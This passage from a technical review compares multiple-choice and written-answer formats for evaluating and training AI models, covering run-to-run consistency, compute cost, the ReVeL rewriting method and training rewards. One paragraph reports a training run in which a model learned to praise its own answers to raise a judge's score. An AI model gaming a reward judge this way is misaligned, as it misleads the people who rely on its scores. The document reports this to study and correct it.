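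High discrimination also doesn't prove that a question tests the right thing, since $r_{pb}$ only measures agreement with the overall score. If strong models are better at exploiting clues in the options, a question full of such clues will discriminate well. A question about an important skill may discriminate badly if most strong models lack that skill.

### Consistency over repeated tries

A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs, which a single run cannot show. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 recent models 544 questions that people find easy, six times each. Of these, 316 came with images. The models wrote their answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them against a reference answer or a list of criteria. Its instructions include a rule for lettered answers, so a few questions may have included answer options.

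The strictest score requires a model to be right every time. If a model gets a question right on $c$ of six runs, the chance that four runs drawn at random are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a group's score is the product of its four questions' values. One failure in six lowers a question's value from 1 to 1/3.

The strict rule makes small differences look large. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 97.8% to 91.2% on a single try and by 92.4% to 63.0% under the strict rule, so the gap grew from 6.6 to 29.4 points. But the margins of error also grew, from 1.5 and 2.6 points to 4.3 and 7.6, so the lead rose only from 2.2 to 3.4 times the combined margin (the square root of the sum of their squares). The strict rule separates these two models better, but the improvement is much smaller than the increase in the raw gap.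 The rule still can't separate GPT-6.2 Sol from GPT-6 Astra, which scored 86.9% and 83.4% with margins of more than 5 points each.

Averaged over the models, about half of the points lost under the strict rule came from questions that a model got right on some runs and wrong on others. Wrongful rejections by the judge explain little of this, since Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the rejected answers and flagged only 3% as possibly correct or defensible. It did not review the accepted answers. Written answers from current models can vary from run to run even on easy questions, so an evaluator who reports a single run should expect some of that variation in the score. Kelly and colleagues did not test a multiple-choice version, so their results don't show whether models would answer more consistently in that format.

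### What each format costs

The format affects compute mainly through the number of tokens a model generates. Reading option probabilities requires no generated tokens, which cut the waiting time by 91% in the training experiment. Part of the reduction came from keeping the processors equally busy. Written answers vary in length, so processors that finish early have to wait for the one with the longest answer.

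A model that reasons before it answers loses this saving in either format. In the DatBench data, Qwen3-VL-8B took 39 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, to answer the full pool of about 577,500 questions, while the version trained to reason took 167 hours. Across the model pairs in the study, reasoning raised mathematics scores by about 37% compared with the ordinary versions but lowered scores for reading text in scenes by about 54%. Wrong answers from reasoning models averaged 1,197 tokens, against 425 for right ones. The limit of 4,096 tokens per answer may explain some of the losses, because it can cut off a model before it reaches its answer.

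Chandak and colleagues found that written answers cost no more than multiple choice, even with a judge, because options can make a model's reasoning longer. With Llama-4-Scout, the judge that agreed best with human graders, the written format could be cheaper. Converting a benchmark to multiple choice also adds the cost of distractors, but an evaluator pays for those once and for a judge with every new model.

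When an evaluator reads option probabilities, a multiple-choice test takes less time per question than a written one but needs more questions to separate two models. If each question takes 9% as long and the test needs 1.8 times as many, it takes about 16% as long as the written test for the same power to separate the models. If the better model knows everything the other knows, the test needs 9.1 times as many questions and takes 82% as long. Most of the time saving is then lost, and few benchmarks have nine times as many good questions available.

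## Rewriting benchmarks and reporting both formats

An evaluator who wants written-answer scores doesn't need to collect new questions, because a language model can rewrite existing multiple-choice ones. The hard part is keeping the answers easy to check. Liu and colleagues, whose rewritten MMMU questions appear in earlier sections, published their method, ReVeL ("Rewrite and Verify by LLM"), at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference.

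### From options to a checkable answer

ReVeL first sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. A fixed rule picks out the numeric ones. A language model then divides the rest into questions with a short keyword answer, questions that need a phrase or sentence, and questions that only make sense with their options. Each type has its own rewriting prompt, which keeps the question's background and changes only the final request. A program checks all the answers except the open ones, which a model judges.

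One question is "What is the manufacturer of the vehicle in the picture?" The options are Mercedes Benz, Ford, BMW, Hyundai and a statement that the image doesn't feature the content. The question makes sense without the options, so ReVeL keeps its wording and replaces them with a hidden list of accepted answers: "BMW", "Bayerische Motoren Werke" and "BMW AG". ReVeL uses another prompt to review such lists. This review can add variants, or reject the question for keyword checking if the possible answers are too broad or too long. A program can then accept "BMW AG" without calling a judge. But no list is complete, and the company's full name, "Bayerische Motoren Werke AG", doesn't exactly match any of the three answers.

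Questions that depend on their options become the true-or-false lists described earlier. One such question shows the view from a car and gives five descriptions of what the car is doing. The accepted answer is "True, False, False, False, False". A program can easily check this list, but the model still sees every option, so the question isn't fully a written-answer one. A model that guesses at random on each statement has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. If it works out that only one statement is true and guesses which, its chance is 1 in 5, the same as in multiple choice.

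The table shows how the questions in four benchmarks were divided. The last column leaves out the true-or-false items.

| Benchmark | Number | Keyword | True or false | Open answer | Checked by rule | Checked by rule, no options shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 39.0% | 6.6% | 50.3% | 4.1% | 95.9% | 45.6% |
| MMMU | 31.3% | 33.5% | 18.2% | 17.0% | 83.0% | 64.8% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 3.3% | 55.7% | 12.6% | 28.4% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
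| MMLU-Pro (text only) | 39.7% | 19.6% | 19.9% | 20.8% | 79.2% | 59.3% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that rules can check 70% to 96% of the items. The figure is 96% for EMMA largely because half of its rewritten questions still show their options. This was deliberate for some chemistry questions, whose answers are molecular structures in a text notation that a judge might compare incorrectly.

The test of ReVeL's checking used 600 responses from GPT-4.1 mini and two Qwen2.5-VL models. ReVeL's mix of rules and a model judge gave the right verdict on 98.5% of them, and a model judge alone on 97.3%. The difference is about seven responses and could be chance. On MMMU the judge alone was more accurate, at 97.3% compared with 96.0%, because ReVeL rejected about 7% of the correct answers and the judge rejected none. Number ranges are one source of such errors, since a model can write the same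 range with "to", "between" or a dash. ReVeL's clearer advantage is that it accepted only 0.3% of wrong answers, compared with 2.0% for the judge. It also needs far fewer calls to a judge.

This test doesn't cover changes to the questions themselves. The example in ReVeL's keyword prompt contains a hint, as the rewritten Goya question does. It turns a question about which statement is true of a molecule into one about how four particular atoms are arranged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting and rewriting can introduce errors.

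### When the format becomes a training reward

Developers also use benchmark-style questions to train models. In the reinforcement learning method that Liu and colleagues used, the model answers each question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The scoring format therefore affects what the model learns.

They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on questions from the ViRL dataset. The table gives average scores on the original and rewritten versions of the four benchmarks above.

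| Model | Training questions | With options | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 36.6% | 21.3% |
| 3B | Multiple-choice | 40.5% | 19.7% |
| 3B | Multiple-choice plus ViRL's own written questions | 41.8% | 21.8% |
| 3B | Rewritten | 40.7% | 28.0% |
| 7B | None | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| 7B | Multiple-choice | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| 7B | Multiple-choice plus ViRL's own written questions | 47.8% | 29.5% |
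| 7B | Rewritten | 46.8% | 34.0% |

The pattern seen for the 7B model on MMMU also holds for the four-benchmark averages and for the smaller model. Judged only by multiple-choice scores, the 7B model trained on multiple choice seems slightly better than the one trained on rewritten questions (47.8% to 46.8%), but it scores 9.3 points lower on written answers. Multiple-choice scores can mislead in the same way when an evaluator compares released models, because the share of multiple-choice questions in their training data varies, from 43% for Mixed-R1 and 45% for VL-Rethinker to 80% for R1-OneVision.

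The gain on the written test is probably somewhat overstated. ReVeL produced both the training questions and the test, so the models practiced the test's answer formats during training, including lists of true-or-false answers. Half of EMMA's items use such lists, and EMMA accounts for almost half of the 3B model's average gain on the written test and about a third of the 7B model's.

The drop in written scores from multiple-choice training also varies. In a separate experiment with 5,000 multiple-choice training questions, the written test used questions with their options simply deleted. The 7B model's written score on MMMU fell from 21.4% to 17.1%, but scores for the other three combinations of model and benchmark fell by less than a percentage point. As the table shows, adding ordinary written questions to the training data prevented the drop.

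Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, explain how multiple choice can reward bad reasoning. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.) Suppose a model reasons wrongly in a share $\epsilon$ of its attempts. In a fraction $\lambda$ of those it guesses at random among $n$ options, and in the rest it still lands on the right option with probability $s$, for instance because the distractors are weak. The share of all attempts that earn an undeserved reward is then

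$$\epsilon\left[(1-\lambda)\,s+\frac{\lambda}{n}\right].$$

If a model's reasoning is flawed in 60% of attempts and it then guesses blindly among four options, it earns an undeserved reward in 15% of all attempts. If weak distractors let it pick the right option in 60% of those flawed attempts, the share rises to 36%.

On this account, better distractors should help, and Guo and colleagues found that they do in text models. They trained models on questions cut to two options and tested them on questions with ten. Training with the most tempting distractor for each question, rather than the least tempting, raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 49.4% to 53.2% and Qwen2-7B's from 39.9% to 47.0%. In medicine, Qwen2 averaged 42.6% after training with improved distractors and 40.4% after training on questions a model had rewritten. Llama averaged 51.9% and 50.5%.

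This is a good argument against discarding multiple-choice training data, but it provides little evidence about written answers, because four of the five medical tests were also multiple-choice. On the fifth, PubMedQA, the improved distractors did better for Qwen2 and slightly worse for Llama. The team also found that models did best when training and test questions had the same number of options, and worse as the gap grew in either direction. Some of what a model learns from multiple choice is therefore specific to the test's layout.

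Removing the options doesn't guarantee that a model learns from the images either. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL on geometry questions with every image replaced by a grey rectangle. When tested with the real images, the 3B model improved about half as much as it would have if trained with the images, and the 7B model improved 78% as much. A higher score after training on visual questions is therefore poor evidence that the model interprets images better.

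Their remedy is to pair images that share a question but have different correct answers, and to give the model credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question scores zero. In two long training runs with real images, the 3B model's geometry score rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while its score on pairs of coordinate plots fell from 45.5% to 41%. Neither written answers nor multiple choice would have revealed this loss without a test designed to detect it.

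Using a judge to score written answers creates another problem in training, because the model can learn to raise its score without giving better answers. *Vero* (2026), which describes a training method for visual reasoning, reports that training without open-ended prompts made models worse at conversation about images. Adding such prompts, with a model judge providing the reward, more than reversed the decline. But in early runs the model began to praise its own answers to get higher marks, and the researchers had to add a penalty for it. ReVeL's rules are less exposed to this problem, since praising a wrong answer, such as "Ford" when the correct one is "BMW", doesn't make it match.

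### What each proposal fixes

Rewriting is one of several proposals for more trustworthy scores. They address different faults, so an evaluator can combine them.

| Proposal | Fault it removes | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite questions and check most answers by rule | Clues and lucky guesses from the options, in items that no longer show them | Missing answer variants, altered questions, and visible options in true-or-false items |
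| Convert where possible and use circular evaluation elsewhere | The same for converted items, and luck from option position in the others | Judge errors, and clues in the content of the remaining options |
| Have the model answer before it sees the options | Help from the options while the model works out its answer | Trouble with labels, and guessing when the model makes its choice |
| Publish the exact layout | Unexplained differences between two evaluations of the same model | The model's sensitivity to that layout |
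| Publish a semantic audit beside the official score | Correct answers that count as errors | Wrong answers that the official rule accepts |

*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the DatBench paper, takes the second approach. Its advantage over ReVeL's true-or-false lists is that the model only has to choose the best option and doesn't need a threshold for calling a statement true. But a benchmark's average then mixes written scores with circular ones, which are strict in different ways. Reporting the two groups separately would avoid this.

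Having a model answer before it sees the options saves the evaluator from grading free text, but it works poorly for models that reason again once the options appear. Raman and colleagues recommend reporting reasoning and selection as separate results. The method also needs questions that make sense without their options, so it doesn't work for questions that begin "Which of the following".

Rosenthal and colleagues recommend publishing the labels and punctuation, checking that the tokeniser keeps each label as a separate token, and adding a written-answer test. They also tried choosing the best layout for each model on one small benchmark and reusing it on others. Layouts chosen on HRBench-4K raised A-OKVQA scores by 65 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 48 points for LLaVA-OV, compared with the standard layout. On the other three benchmarks, the average change across models was between −1.0 and +0.7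 points. Choosing a layout this way mainly prevents severe failures, but models no longer receive identical prompts. That seems acceptable if the alternative is to mark a model wrong because it wrote a bracket.

For written answers, Ye and colleagues suggest reporting the official score, the mix of answer types, an audit of the rejected answers, and a separate count of empty, partial or badly formatted replies. Their audit swapped one pair of neighbouring models on TextVQA and one on DocVQA, but otherwise left the order of the four open models unchanged. They warn that small gaps are still hard to interpret, because the average correction was larger than the smallest gap between neighbouring models on three benchmarks. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because only differences between the models' corrections change the gaps. On TextVQA, Llama-3.2 led InternVL3 by 84.0% to 82.7%, but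 InternVL3 gained more from the audit and finished ahead by 87.5% to 87.4%.

### Choosing a format for a purpose

A team training a 7B model may want to compare saved versions every few hundred steps. Such evaluation can use a lot of compute; it reportedly took nearly 20% of the computing budget for the later training stages of the open model OLMo 3. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* recommends the small DatBench subset for these frequent comparisons and the full set for final reports. A multiple-choice test scored from option probabilities also takes little compute, but the team should add a few hundred questions with written answers that a program can check. It should plot the two scores separately, because their average can hide changes in opposite directions. When Liu and colleagues trained their 7B model on multiple choice, the average only went from 36.1% to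 36.3%, although each score had moved by about 4 points. If the training reward uses one format, the score on the other is the more informative check. A team with a much larger model should also make its own selection of questions, because DatBench's selection is based on models of up to about 10 billion parameters.

Someone comparing two released models usually doesn't know how much multiple-choice training each has had. Testing in both formats is therefore worthwhile, with the same questions for both models, a few layouts for the multiple-choice version, and one fixed judge for the written version. If one model leads in both formats by more than the scores vary between layouts and judges, the choice is easy. If each leads in one format, averaging the scores would hide that difference, which is the most useful result, and the person choosing should give more weight to the format closer to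 the intended use.

People usually question models without supplying answer options. Raman and colleagues cite a study of ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple choice. In Meta's announcement of its Llama 3.1 models, 66% of the tasks were multiple-choice. The conversations are a few years old and came from people who chose to share them, so the 7.2% is only a rough guide, but the gap is large.

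For an app that tells blind shoppers what they are holding, the best test would use shoppers' own photographs, the app's own prompt, and a judge that accepts any answer specific enough to be useful. The judge might accept "a tin of chopped tomatoes" without the brand, but not "a tin". An accounting program that copies invoice totals into a database needs a stricter test. If the database field accepts only a number, a string-matching rule should reject "The total is 450 euros".

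Multiple choice is the realistic test when the software supplies a list of answers. If a wildlife survey program uses a model to assign each photograph to one of 40 species, the test should offer the same 40 names in the same layout. A score from a test with four options would be a much weaker guide to how well the program will work, because the model would have only three wrong species to rule out instead of 39.
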